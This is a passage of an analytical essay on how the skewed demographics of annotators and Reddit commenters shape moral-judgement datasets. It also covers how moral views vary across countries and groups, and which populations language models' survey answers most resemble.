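Annotators wrote the rules in Social Chemistry 101, so the youth and sex of AITA's posters affect which situations enter the dataset but do not directly affect its judgements.

Forbes and colleagues published a profile of their 137 annotators. Of these, 55% were women and 89% were white, while 7% were Black, compared with about 13% of the US population. The largest age group was 30 to 39. A bachelor's degree was the education level of 44%, and 94% had lived in the United States for at least ten years. The annotators are older than AITA's users and much closer to an even split between the sexes, so the forum's two most visible skews, age and sex, mostly disappear among them. The annotators also have a racial skew, which may or may not exist on the forum, since AITA posters don't usually give their race.

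The small number of people is at least as much of a problem as the mix. Seven per cent of 137 is about ten. If those ten Black annotators worked at the average rate, they wrote some 20,000 of the 292,000 rules of thumb, and whatever the dataset contains of Black Americans' moral views is what ten people happened to think. A perfectly random sample of 137 Americans would still have a margin of error of about 8 points on a yes-or-no question:

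1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 137) ≈ 0.084

The real margin of error is wider, because these annotators were not a random sample. They had signed up for online piecework, qualified for it and kept doing it. An annotator's two-thousandth rule covers a new situation without adding another person's judgement, so the 1.7 million judgements in Norm Bank are a poor guide to how many people it represents.

Other teams report less about their annotators than Forbes and colleagues do. In their study of Delphi, *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir (2022) point to gaps in the annotator information reported for its source datasets. Where the labels come from AITA, the people judging did not fill in a form about themselves.

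| Labels | Who judged | What is known about the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | 137 annotators | Sex, race, age, education, years in the United States |
| ETHICS, short examples | Annotators | Country (United States, Canada or Britain) |
| Scruples, anecdotes | AITA commenters | Sex and age for about 2% of the forum's commenters, from Hou and colleagues |
| ETHICS, long cases | AITA voters | Almost nothing |

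(The people who rate a chatbot's answers during post-training are yet another workforce.)

Social Chemistry 101 is closer to the best of these datasets than the worst, because its skew is on record. A researcher who knows that 89% of the annotators are white can test whether white and non-white annotators wrote different rules, and reweight them if so. Researchers can't do this with ETHICS's AITA cases because there is no demographic data to reweight by.

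### How much a skewed crowd moves a verdict

If women write four-fifths of AITA's comments, the forum might treat men unfairly, but studies disagree on whether it does. Botzer, Gu and Weninger (2023) reported in *Analysis of Moral Judgment on Reddit* that the forum judges men more harshly. Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Moral judgments in online discourse are not biased by gender*. They matched stories that describe similar situations but have narrators of different sexes, and found that the narrator's sex made no general difference to the verdict, although men received harsher verdicts in stories about friendships and relationships.

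Both results could be right. If the men who post on AITA tend to confess to worse behaviour than the women, they will receive more blame even from commenters who ignore the poster's sex. Matching stories removes that difference, so Betti and colleagues have the better evidence on whether commenters are biased. But a model trained on the unmatched verdicts can learn to associate men with blame if men's posts attract more of it, whatever the reason.

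Neither study looked at who was judging, which a skew in the crowd would affect. Hou and colleagues did, by fitting a regression to their 126,716 comments with a verdict of "not to blame" as the outcome. They counted "nobody is at fault" as clearing the poster and "everyone is at fault" as blaming them. The model includes the sex and age of both poster and commenter, and the topic, length and score of the post. It also allows for some posts being easier to forgive and some commenters being more forgiving.

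With all that held constant, commenters were 3.18 percentage points more likely to clear a poster of their own sex (95% confidence interval 2.54 to 3.81). The effect is almost certainly real, but it is small. About 70% of all the comments cleared the poster, and the difference between stories about romance and stories about strangers was larger, at 5.56 points.

This is enough to estimate what the surplus of women does. On posts by women, women wrote 67,984 of the 83,247 comments, or 82%. Call the rate at which men clear a woman *m*. Women clear her at a rate of *m* + 3.18, so the crowd as a whole clears her at

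*m* + 0.82 × 3.18 = *m* + 2.6

With equal numbers of men and women commenting, the rate would be

*m* + 0.50 × 3.18 = *m* + 1.6

If men and women commented in equal numbers, the share of verdicts in a female poster's favor would therefore fall by one percentage point. A male poster's share would rise by about as much, because women also wrote 80% of the comments on men's posts. The median thread in Scruples has eight verdicts, so one point is less than a tenth of a vote and would very rarely change which side has the majority.

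In the error formula, the demographic skew, *q* − *p*, is multiplied by the moral difference, *a* − *b*. Here the skew is large, at 0.32, but the moral difference is only 3.18 points, so the resulting error is about 1 point. Critics of web data often stop once they have shown that *q* − *p* is large. For this trait on this forum, that would suggest the verdicts are much further off than they are.

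The effect varies with the sex of the poster's opponent. When the opponent is of the other sex, commenters favour their own sex by 5.43 points, and balancing the commenters by sex would shift verdicts on women's posts by about 1.7 points. When the two are of the same sex, the effect is −0.29 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Commenters seem to take sides in quarrels between men and women rather than being kinder to their own sex in general.

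Age has a similar effect. Each time the ratio of the commenter's age to the poster's shrinks by a factor of 1.5, the commenter becomes 1.03 points more likely to clear the poster. A 54-year-old judging a 24-year-old is two such steps away from a 24-year-old judging the same person, so the older commenter would on average be about two points less likely to clear the poster. The effect is stronger among young commenters and is no longer statistically significant by age 38. A crowd of people in their twenties judging their peers will be slightly too lenient.

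These numbers are only partly reassuring, because the calculation changes just the match between commenter and poster and leaves out any general difference between the sexes. If women were stricter than men with everybody, for example, a balanced crowd would be more lenient with everybody, and the one-point figure wouldn't include that.

The more serious reason is that every man in the sample both comments on AITA and has posted his own story there. Such men may well judge more like the women on the forum than like men who have never heard of it. The small gap between the sexes shows that AITA's male and female members mostly agree, which is partly to be expected of people who chose the same pastime and learned the same customs. It doesn't measure how far the forum as a whole differs from outsiders. Moral differences by education, religion or country might be larger, but AITA has no shorthand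 like "F29" from which to estimate them.

### Verdicts that depend on other verdicts

Commenters on AITA can read other comments before adding their own, and the comments with the most votes are usually the easiest to find. Each verdict, counted so far as one person's opinion, may therefore partly reflect what that person had already read.

Chen and colleagues tested how learning about AITA users' verdicts affects people's own judgments. They picked 135 AITA dilemmas, each with at least 50 verdicts, and deliberately included many on which the forum was divided. Each of 2,159 participants read two dilemmas, decided whether the poster was at fault and said how confident they were. Some then saw what percentage of AITA users agreed and disagreed with them, others saw how certain each side had sounded, and others saw both. This information appeared as percentages and rows of small human icons,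 without any arguments. A control group instead chose a topic label for the dilemma. Everyone then judged the dilemma again.

In the control group, 5.3% of judgements weakened, meaning the participant switched sides or became less confident. The figure was 15.9% among participants who saw how the crowd had split, 10.6% among those who saw only how certain each side was, and 12.1% among those who saw both. A participant's judgement was more likely to weaken when more of the crowd disagreed with it.

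The information also made people more confident. Among those who could become more confident, 8.6% did so in the control group, compared with 21% to 26% in the other three groups. People in a minority were less likely to weaken when their own side sounded at least as certain as the majority. So although a crowd can suppress dissent, a small group of very confident commenters may help others keep a minority view.

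The 15.9% includes people who kept their verdict but felt less sure of it, so the share of votes that flipped is smaller. A forum vote wouldn't register that loss of confidence. On the other hand, participants had to answer again whatever they had seen, while a Reddit reader who disagrees with 200 commenters can just close the page, which makes the thread look more united than its readers are. The experiment couldn't measure this silence, and it may matter more than people changing their minds. Participants had also made up their minds before seeing the crowd's view, whereas someone who reads the comments first may have no view of their own to defend. The strength of the effect on the live forum is therefore uncertain, but it is probably not zero.

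Even weak influence matters a lot for large threads. If *n* votes are independent, the uncertainty in their average shrinks steadily as *n* grows. If any two votes in a thread have a correlation of *ρ* because voters influence one another, the thread carries only as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent votes. Take *ρ* = 0.05, a made-up but modest figure. Eight verdicts are then worth about six independent ones, which is hardly a loss. Two thousand votes are worth about twenty. Adding more votes barely helps, because with this *ρ* the total can never exceed 1/0.05, or 20.

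The problem therefore mainly affects ETHICS, which treats an AITA post with 95% agreement as clear-cut. Some of those posts surely are. Others may have reached 95% only because the first popular comment persuaded or silenced dissenters, when perhaps 80% of readers would have agreed if each had judged alone. The 95% filter doesn't distinguish between these cases, and it will tend to select threads where this snowball effect was strongest.

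Scruples has a milder version of the problem. Its threads are mostly small, so they lose little information, but models have to predict how the votes split. If people in the minority soften their judgments or leave, the recorded splits will be more lopsided than the underlying opinions, and a model trained on them will underestimate how much people disagree. Paid annotators who work alone don't have this problem, though they may have others. A fairly cheap check would be to show a few hundred AITA posts, without the comments, to people who judge them separately, and see how many of the 95% verdicts still get 95% agreement.

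## How far moral judgement differs between peoples

A narrow sample distorts a dataset only to the extent that the people it leaves out would have judged differently. This difference is the *a* − *b* in the error formula, and researchers can estimate it by asking people in many countries the same moral questions. It varies widely by question, from near the maximum possible on homosexuality to small on laughing out loud in a library.

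### Divorce and homosexuality

Interviewers for the World Values Survey ask people how justifiable various acts are, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Equaldex's *Justifiability of homosexuality*, a tabulation by a site that tracks gay and transgender rights, covers 88 countries and territories surveyed between 2017 and 2022. It counts answers of 1 to 3 as "not justifiable" and 8 to 10 as "justifiable".

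| Homosexuality | Not justifiable | Justifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 8% | 80% |
| Japan | 15% | 43% |
| Brazil | 33% | 25% |
| China | 80% | 7% |
| Nigeria | 94% | 2% |
| Average of the 88 places | 51% | 23% |

A panel made up only of Swedes would condemn homosexuality 43 percentage points less often than the average of the 88 places. (The average counts Cyprus as much as China, so it isn't the figure for humanity.)

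Rich Western countries also differ among themselves. According to King's College London's *UK now among most socially liberal of countries* (2023), which uses the same survey, 79% of Swedes call divorce justifiable, compared with 64% of Britons, 40% of Italians and 38% of Americans. Casual sex is called justifiable by 48% of people in Australia and 26% in France.

The American figure on divorce reflects mixed views rather than widespread disapproval. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of survey data, gives the unweighted count for each of the ten points. Of the 2,571 Americans who answered in 2017, 39% chose 8 to 10, half chose 4 to 7, and 10% chose 1 to 3. The most common answer was 5. Swedes and Americans seem to differ mainly in how fully they accept divorce, and few people in either country would call it wrong.

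A national mean can mislead in a similar way. The American mean is about 6.6, but only a fifth of respondents chose 6 or 7. Brazilians' answers on homosexuality would also average somewhere near the middle, even though two large groups of Brazilians disagree with each other.

These gaps are probably bigger than those in a typical value dataset, because builders such as Hendrycks and colleagues left out the most divisive topics. But such topics can still appear as background to a family quarrel. Whether to skip a brother's wedding is an ordinary AITA question, but if he is marrying a man, the answer may depend on the reader's view of same-sex marriage.

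### Which concerns carry weight

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is meant to show what people care about when they judge, which differences over single acts don't reveal. But people in different populations respond to the original version's items in different patterns, so researchers can't safely compare their scores. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced a new version, which splits fairness into equality, meaning equal shares, and proportionality, meaning rewards that match contributions. People rate its 36 statements from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well").

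They gave it to 3,902 people in 19 nations. Six of the nations show the range of average scores on three of the concerns:

| | Care | Loyalty | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.38 | 4.42 | 4.19 |
| Nigeria | 4.32 | 4.11 | 3.80 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 3.87 | 3.25 |
| New Zealand | 3.84 | 3.22 | 2.58 |
| Ireland | 4.01 | 3.29 | 2.51 |
| Japan | 3.03 | 2.66 | 2.63 |

Egypt and Ireland are fairly close on care and far apart on purity. If scores within each country follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Irish person would outscore a randomly chosen Egyptian about 35% of the time on care and about 7% on purity.

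Atari and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared each nation's scores with its cultural distance from the United States. The correlation was 0.43 for purity and between 0.15 and 0.25 for the other five moral concerns. American annotators are therefore likely to be least typical of the world when judging acts that people find degrading or unclean, and more typical when judging acts that hurt someone.

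Japan's scores may not be directly comparable with other countries'. They are the lowest of the 19 nations on every concern except purity, and on care the next lowest nation scores more than half a point higher. The Japanese probably don't care that much less about suffering than everyone else. They may avoid the top of the scale, a habit that varies between cultures. Comparing scores within a country avoids this problem. Irish respondents rate purity about a point below the average of their other five concerns, while Japanese respondents rate it only about 0.1 below. So although the two countries have nearly the same raw purity score, purity probably matters more in Japan.

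In the Moral Machine, an online game, players chose whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad and colleagues analysed some 40 million choices from 233 countries and territories. Players generally preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The countries fell into three broad clusters, which the team called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in the Southern one.

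These differences are mostly in strength rather than direction. The players were volunteers, and most were college-educated men in their twenties and thirties, so the sample is skewed in some of the same ways as Reddit's users. If people who play online games about ethics differ less between countries than the general populations do, the real differences are larger than the data show.

### Where peoples agree

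Some of the support for a shared moral core comes from anthropology. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgements of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting others' property. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people could admire open theft as a show of dominance.

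Social science rarely finds agreement this close to unanimous, but the agreement is about each behaviour on its own. People can all approve of helping kin and of dividing things fairly, yet disagree about whether a man should give his nephew a job. Most of the forum's posts are about conflicts like that, because people rarely ask strangers to judge a single value, such as bravery, on its own.

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) examines judgements closer to those in a value dataset. The researchers surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours, such as arguing, eating, flirting and using a phone, in each of 10 settings, such as a bus, a library and a funeral. Participants rated the 150 combinations on a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate". Other participants said whether someone who disapproved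 would object that the behaviour was vulgar, was inconsiderate or made no sense.

Judgements varied much more between settings than between societies. People nearly everywhere put the combinations in a similar order and agreed on the objections, for example that kissing in a job interview is vulgar and laughing out loud in a library is inconsiderate. When the team split the societies into two halves by their moral values, the halves' ratings correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lack of sense.

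What varied was how much the objections counted. To measure this, the researchers posed nine dilemmas that set harm to individuals against things like loyalty and purity. Societies' scores ran from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden, and each extra point went with an average rating 0.28 higher, meaning more permissive. The predicted gap between Ethiopia and Sweden is

(1.3 − (−1.9)) × 0.28 ≈ 0.9

or about 0.9 of a point on the six-point scale. That won't make cursing at a funeral acceptable anywhere, but it can easily push a borderline behaviour from "slightly appropriate" to "slightly inappropriate".

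The amount of agreement also depends partly on which situations the survey included. Because the researchers included extremes, such as shouting at a funeral and chatting in a park, they were bound to find that settings matter a lot. With only borderline cases, differences between societies would account for more of the variation. The data also lack some of the most likely disagreements, because the team dropped kissing from the survey in Saudi Arabia, and both kissing and flirting in Kuwait, to satisfy local ethics reviewers.

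Most of the samples were convenience samples, with an average age of 27 and more students than non-students. This is less of a concern because students and non-students hardly differed in their values, and the societies' scores on matters such as divorce and abortion correlated at 0.72 with those from representative surveys.

A third kind of evidence is about who deserves moral concern. *Exploring cultural and individual differences in the hierarchy of moral concern* (2026) analysed answers from 6,665 people in 41 cultural groups. The participants, who were students according to *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?* (Dolan, 2026), sorted 30 people, animals and things into four rings by how much moral standing each should have. American studies had found a regular order: family and friends first, then members of one's own group, outsiders, the environment, and finally criminals such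 as murderers.

On average across the 41 groups, 11 of the 13 rankings that make up this order held. Family ranked highest and murderers lowest. The groups agreed less about the middle of the order, and only 21 of them put foreign citizens and political opponents above coral reefs and old forests. Countries culturally closer to the United States also had orders more like the American one, as the narrow-public answer would predict.

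Individuals disagree about the middle of the order too. In surveys covering hundreds of thousands of people, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, in *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*, found that at least a quarter valued nature above human beings. In the preprint, *Cross-Cultural Insights into Moral Expansiveness*, about 35% valued human beings above nature. People in the same country disagree on this question, so no choice of country would give a dataset the "human" answer.

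### Individuals differ more than nations do

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive various social media comments were. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in the ratings, differences between countries for 2.9%, and differences between world regions for 0.7%. The rest presumably came from the comments themselves and from noise.

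It would be easy to conclude that nationality hardly matters. For a single judgement that's roughly right, but it is wrong for a large pool of judgements, because individual quirks average out and a shared national leaning doesn't. If *n* annotators from one country rate a comment, the part of the error due to individuals shrinks to 39.5/*n*, while the part due to country and region stays at 3.6. The two are equal when

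39.5 / *n* = 3.6, so *n* ≈ 11

Each rule of thumb in Social Chemistry 101 was written by one person, so its content depends far more on who that person is than on their being American. Across all 137 annotators, however, the national leaning is about 12 times as large as the effect of individual differences. The rules in a dataset can therefore vary widely from one to the next while the dataset as a whole leans consistently towards one country.

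The 3.6% figure is probably too low. Davani and colleagues accepted only people who said they read and write English very well, and such people in Egypt and Canada are likely to resemble one another more than Egyptians and Canadians in general do. Their model also measures how readily people take offence overall, so the figure would not show a difference between two countries where people take offence equally readily on average but at different things.

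Nationality also accounts for more of the variation in some moral concerns than in others. If the 19 nations in the Moral Foundations study are treated as equal in size, the published means and standard deviations imply that nationality accounts for about 30% of the variation in purity scores and 14% in care scores. Without Japan, the care figure drops to 7%.

Even the national differences in purity scores may reflect religion rather than nationality. The average purity score was 3.94 among Muslims, 3.21 among Christians and 2.45 among people with no religion, and differences between these three groups account for 46% of the variation. A secular Moroccan may well be closer to a secular Belgian than to a devout Moroccan. Recruiting annotators by country would not capture that, particularly if those who sign up in each country are young, secular English speakers.

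Views on ordinary dishonesty can differ by age within a country. King's College London reports that 24% of Britons think dodging a fare on public transport may be justifiable, compared with 56% of 18- to 24-year-olds. On this question, the majority view in a British forum of people that age would be the opposite of the national one.

National averages also describe some nations better than others. *Cultural and personal values interact to predict divorce* (2025) reports that people's own values influenced their views on divorce more in countries that prize autonomy. If that holds for other topics, a small group of American annotators may not represent even Americans well.

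### Shared, graded and disputed items

This evidence suggests sorting the items in a value dataset into three classes, according to how *a* − *b* behaves.

| Class | What differs between peoples | Example | Effect of a narrow sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Almost nothing | Punching someone who has done nothing | None worth worrying about |
| Graded | How much an objection counts, or what local custom allows | Greeting a colleague with a kiss | Borderline labels flip |
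| Disputed | Which side the majority is on | Cutting off one's parents | The label records one side's answer |

None of the studies asked about these three examples, so their classification here is inferred. Punching someone falls under harm to individuals, where moral concern varies least. Whether a kiss is an acceptable greeting depends on custom and setting, like the behaviours in the everyday-norms survey. The reasons for calling the third example disputed are given below.

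The classes also change at different rates. Between the early 2000s and 2023–24, everyday norms changed little in the 22 societies where researchers could compare them. Where norms did change, most societies moved in the same direction, and crying became more acceptable in all 22. By contrast, the share of Britons who call homosexuality justifiable doubled from 33% to 66% between 2009 and 2022. Labels that annotators wrote in 2020 are probably still accurate for everyday conduct, such as running a blender at 5am, but less reliable for sexual morality, even as a record of the annotators' own views.

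It is harder to establish how much of an AITA-based dataset falls into each class. The closest available count is Hou and colleagues' topic breakdown, in which family and romance are the main topics and very few posts concern strangers. The evidence of agreement is strongest for conduct among strangers in public places. The everyday-norms survey is therefore good evidence of agreement on the short, tame items in Social Chemistry 101 and ETHICS, but offers little evidence about most of AITA.

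A post's topic doesn't determine its class. Stealing from a sister is a family matter, but it is almost certainly a shared item. Still, people tend to post when they are in doubt or when someone close to them disagrees, which selects for borderline cases. Graded items are therefore probably the largest class on AITA, with a disputed minority concentrated in family posts. The 95% filter in ETHICS removes many of the graded items, but not the disputed items on which the forum's users happen to agree.

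### Family duty

AITA is largely about family, so it matters whether peoples agree on what relatives owe one another. For decades, survey evidence suggested that they did, although psychologists expected East Asians to score higher than Westerners on collectivism, the tendency to put the group before the individual. *How a misunderstanding knocked 30 years of collectivism research off course* (Talhelm et al., 2026) describes a review that pooled 76 studies and found no reliable difference. In one earlier comparison, Chinese participants valued independence more than Americans did.

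Researchers had two explanations for why the old questionnaires missed cultural differences. People in some cultures agree more readily with any survey statement, and people rate themselves against their neighbours, so an American who phones home every week may feel unusually devoted. Talhelm and colleagues accept that both happen but think the main fault was in the concept, because the questionnaires mixed up general warmth towards others with binding duties in close relationships. The team wrote a new scale about responsibilities and roles, tested it on 12,000 people in 100 cultures (Dolan, 2026, *Massive study upends our understanding of the psychology of collectivism*), and found the cultural differences that the old questionnaires had missed.

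The distinction fits AITA's disputes rather well. For example, an adult might stop speaking to a cold and critical mother. If children's duty to their parents grows out of affection, the mother has largely forfeited her claim to it, whereas if the duty comes with being a son or daughter, her coldness is sad but changes little. Two people who love their own mothers equally could therefore give opposite verdicts, and asking them how much family matters wouldn't reveal why.

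These differences are compatible with the evidence that all 60 societies consider helping kin good and that family comes first in every ranking of moral concern. Peoples can agree on both and still disagree about what to do when a duty to relatives conflicts with another duty. One of the nine dilemmas in the everyday-norms survey is whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. The published scores combine all nine dilemmas, so they don't show the answers to this one separately, but the gap between Ethiopia's and Sweden's scores suggests that those answers differ a lot.

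Nobody in these studies judged an actual AITA post, and how people rate duties on a scale is weak evidence of how they would judge a particular daughter. Details of the story, such as whether the mother is ill or who else could look after her, might make their verdicts more alike. Still, if AITA's voters mostly see family duty as something that parents can forfeit, a post like this one could pass the 95% filter and enter ETHICS as a clear case of "not wrong".

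## Which populations models resemble

Populations differ in how they answer some moral questions, so researchers can give a model survey questions and see which countries, age groups or income brackets its answers most resemble. Since 2023, most of these comparisons have found that models answer most like people in rich Western countries, and often like the better educated and less religious people within them. But sometimes even the closest group's answers are not very similar to the model's, and on some moral questions a model's answers are unlike those of almost any population.

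### From survey answers to a similarity score

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls. They recorded the probability that each model assigned to each option, which gives a spread of answers, as a human sample does. When a company doesn't reveal these probabilities, researchers can ask the model the same question many times and count the answers.

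The options usually have an order, such as "not at all" to "a great deal", and a good measure should treat a near miss as better than a far one. The Wasserstein distance, *W*, does this. It is the least total movement that would turn one spread of answers into the other, where moving everybody by one option counts as 1. With *N* options, *W* can't be larger than *N* − 1, so

similarity = 1 − *W*/(*N* − 1)

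runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two spreads are identical. Santurkar and colleagues average this over all the questions.

Suppose 10% of people choose the first of four options, 20% the second, 30% the third and 40% the last, and a model always picks the last. To match the model, 10% of people would have to move three steps, 20% two steps and 30% one step:

*W* = 0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.0

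The score is 1 − 1.0/3, or about 0.67.

That number means little by itself. A model that picked one of the four options at random would score about 0.83 with the same people, although it has learned nothing about them. It would score the same with a population whose shares were reversed, 40/30/20/10, while the model that always picks the last option would score only 0.33 there. The difference between a model's scores with two groups is therefore more informative, and here it is zero for the random model and large for the other.

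*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) lists several other measures from earlier work, and warns that scores which treat each answer separately can overestimate how well a model matches a population. For example, a model might reproduce the share of people in a country who go to church and the share who accept divorce, without reproducing the tendency of churchgoers to reject divorce.

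### The first comparisons

Santurkar and colleagues asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 questions and compared their answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. Every group's answers were closer to those of the American public as a whole than any model's were. The base models most resembled people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's post-trained models most resembled liberal, educated and well-off people.

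A model can lean toward a group and still resemble that group less than another model does. OpenAI's post-trained text-davinci-003 leaned liberal, scoring 0.721 with liberals and 0.661 with very conservative people. But ada, a small base model whose closest group was moderates, scored 0.798 with liberals. The post-trained model scored lower because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and no group of humans agrees that much.

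Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They gave an Anthropic model 2,556 questions from two international surveys and measured similarity with a different formula, which ignores the order of the options. The model's answers were closest to those of the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Again, the model sometimes differed widely even from the populations it most resembled. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it.

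Ramezani and Xu (2023) tested whether models can predict the moral norms of different countries. They found that models can sometimes capture considerable cultural variety, although a model can predict a country's norms without its own answers following them.

In the best-known of these early studies, *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) put World Values Survey questions to OpenAI's GPT, collected 1,000 answers to each, and compared the averages with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. Across 262 survey variables, GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest away.

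They then gave each nation a similarity score, the correlation between its average answers and GPT's, and compared these scores with the nation's cultural distance from the United States. Across the 49 nations with data on both, GPT tended to resemble a nation less the greater that distance was (*r* = −0.70). Cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in how well GPT matched different nations (*r*² = 0.49).

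A correlation measures whether two sets of answers rise and fall together, not whether they are at the same level. If a country's averages on three questions are 2, 4 and 6 and a model answers 5, 7 and 9, the correlation is 1, even though the model's answers are all three points too high. GPT's answers could therefore correlate strongly with a Western country's and still differ from them on every question. Atari and colleagues found that GPT was an outlier from all the human populations on two of the main dimensions along which nations differ.

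GPT from 2023 is long out of date, but the finding still seems to hold. Atari said in an interview with MacAndrew (2026), *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, that the team had repeated the analysis with newer models, and with the questions in Spanish, and got largely the same result.

### Recent chatbots and 50,000 Europeans

Most of this work compared models either with whole countries or with groups inside one country. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) of Ghent University did both at once in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. They used the European Social Survey, which interviewed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They preferred it to the World Values Survey partly because the latter's questions and published results were probably in the models' training data.

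Wightman and colleagues chose 47 questions on values and opinions, including trust, climate change, gender equality, gay rights and whether children should learn obedience. They asked ten models each question 20 times, in English, and took each model's most common answer. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral (a French company) and DeepSeek (a Chinese one). They included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with Mistral Medium 3.5 counted twice because it was tested at two levels of reasoning effort. The researchers dropped eight items that at least one model never answered. Most of these were about controversial topics or particular institutions, so the comparison leaves out some of the questions where a lean would be most visible.

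Each person gets a score with each model. If the person's answer to a question is *a*ₚ, the model's is *a*ₘ and there are *R* options, the score for that question is

1 − |*a*ₚ − *a*ₘ|/*R*

and the overall score is the average over all questions. This is a close relative of the Wasserstein score. When a model always gives the same answer, *W* is simply the average gap between that answer and people's answers. But Wightman and colleagues divide by the number of options rather than by one less, which raises the result. The model in the four-option example would get 0.75 from them instead of 0.67, so their figures can't be compared directly with those of Santurkar and colleagues.

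The average score over all respondents ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. A model can raise its average by answering near the middle of the scale, so Claude's higher score doesn't show that it understands Europeans better. If people's answers were spread evenly over five options, a model that always answered 3 would score 0.76 and one that always answered 5 would score 0.60, even if neither had learned anything about those people. The two models with the highest averages, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, both tend to answer near the middle. Wightman and colleagues also found that the averages shifted noticeably when they resampled the models' answers, while the differences between groups of people stayed about the same, so they rely on those differences.

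In each row of the table, models are closer to the group named first. The last column converts the gap into steps on a five-option question.

| Groups compared | Gap in score | Steps on a five-option question |
|---|---|---|
| Swedes and Bulgarians | 0.090 | 0.45 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 | 0.26 |
| People who feel most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 | 0.19 |
| Women and men | 0.010 | 0.05 |

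Averaged over dozens of five-option questions, the models' answers were about half a step closer to a Swede's than to a Bulgarian's. They were generally most similar to answers from Scandinavian and central European countries, and least similar to those from some Balkan and Baltic countries. Across the population as a whole, similarity rose with education, income and occupational class and fell with religiosity. The lean that earlier researchers had found between countries therefore also appears between people within Europe.

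A few topics may explain much of this. Wightman and colleagues note that several questions concern gay rights and gender equality, on which most models either refuse to answer or favour equal rights. People with traditional views will score lower on those questions whatever they think about honesty or kindness. Homosexuality is also one of the topics on which populations differ most, and Swedes are among the most accepting of it. So the models may resemble Swedes mainly in being socially liberal.

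Some of the results don't fit the usual picture of a young, urban web user. The models matched people living on farms or in the countryside better than people in big cities. People who spend the most time online were a good match, as one might expect if they wrote more of the training text, but so were those who spend the least. On average, the models matched the youngest and oldest people worst, although this varied a lot from model to model.

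#### Country against everything else

Wightman and colleagues also tested how well country alone predicted a person's score. Country explained 7.3% of the variation between people for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other models. For every model, country explained at least about as much of the variation as 15 personal characteristics combined, including education, income, religion and age.

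Countries differ in how many graduates or believers they have, so education or religion could explain part of the effect of country. To check, the team reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of people, but the differences between countries barely shrank. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241. People with similar education and income evidently still differ between countries such as Bulgaria and Sweden.

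The best predictions, which combined country with all 15 characteristics, explained between 28% (DeepSeek V4) and 43% (Claude Opus 4.7) of the variation. More than half of the variation is therefore between people who share a country and those characteristics, which is a good reason not to treat "the Swedish view" as something every Swede holds.

These shares are not directly comparable to the much smaller 2.9% that Davani and colleagues attributed to countries. Their figure was for single ratings, while each score here averages a person's answers to dozens of questions, which cancels out a lot of individual noise.

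How much country explains also depends on the questions. It explained much less for the GPT and DeepSeek models and for Mistral Medium on the 21 most abstract questions, which describe an imaginary person who values tradition, success or adventure and ask how similar the respondent is to that person. Concrete questions about gay couples or climate policy probably reflect more of a country's politics.

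#### Does a model resemble its maker's society?

Wightman and colleagues found that American, French and Chinese models lean broadly the same way. This is some evidence against the idea that models resemble the societies of their makers, since DeepSeek's models should then lean differently from OpenAI's. It is not a full test, because their survey has no Chinese respondents and they asked everything in English.

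In July 2026, *The Economist* put World Values Survey questions to 25 leading models. Tunguz (2026), an investor who summarised the results, reports that choices made in training predicted a model's answers better than its maker did. Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen gave similar answers, as did GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, while R1's answers were far from those of the later DeepSeek V4 Flash. A second-hand summary is weak evidence on its own, but such a large difference between two models from the same company is hard to explain by nationality.

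### Moral questions in local languages

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, used only the moral questions from general opinion surveys, which also cover trust, politics and the climate. They took 13 acts covered by both the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, from dodging fares to euthanasia, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rate how justifiable each one is on a scale of 1 to 10. For each country, they used the languages of the original interviews. For Switzerland, for example, they weighted the model's answers in German, French and Italian by the share of interviews in each language.

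The fit was best for English-speaking and Western European countries and worse elsewhere, even though the model answered in the local language. It also varied a great deal by subject.

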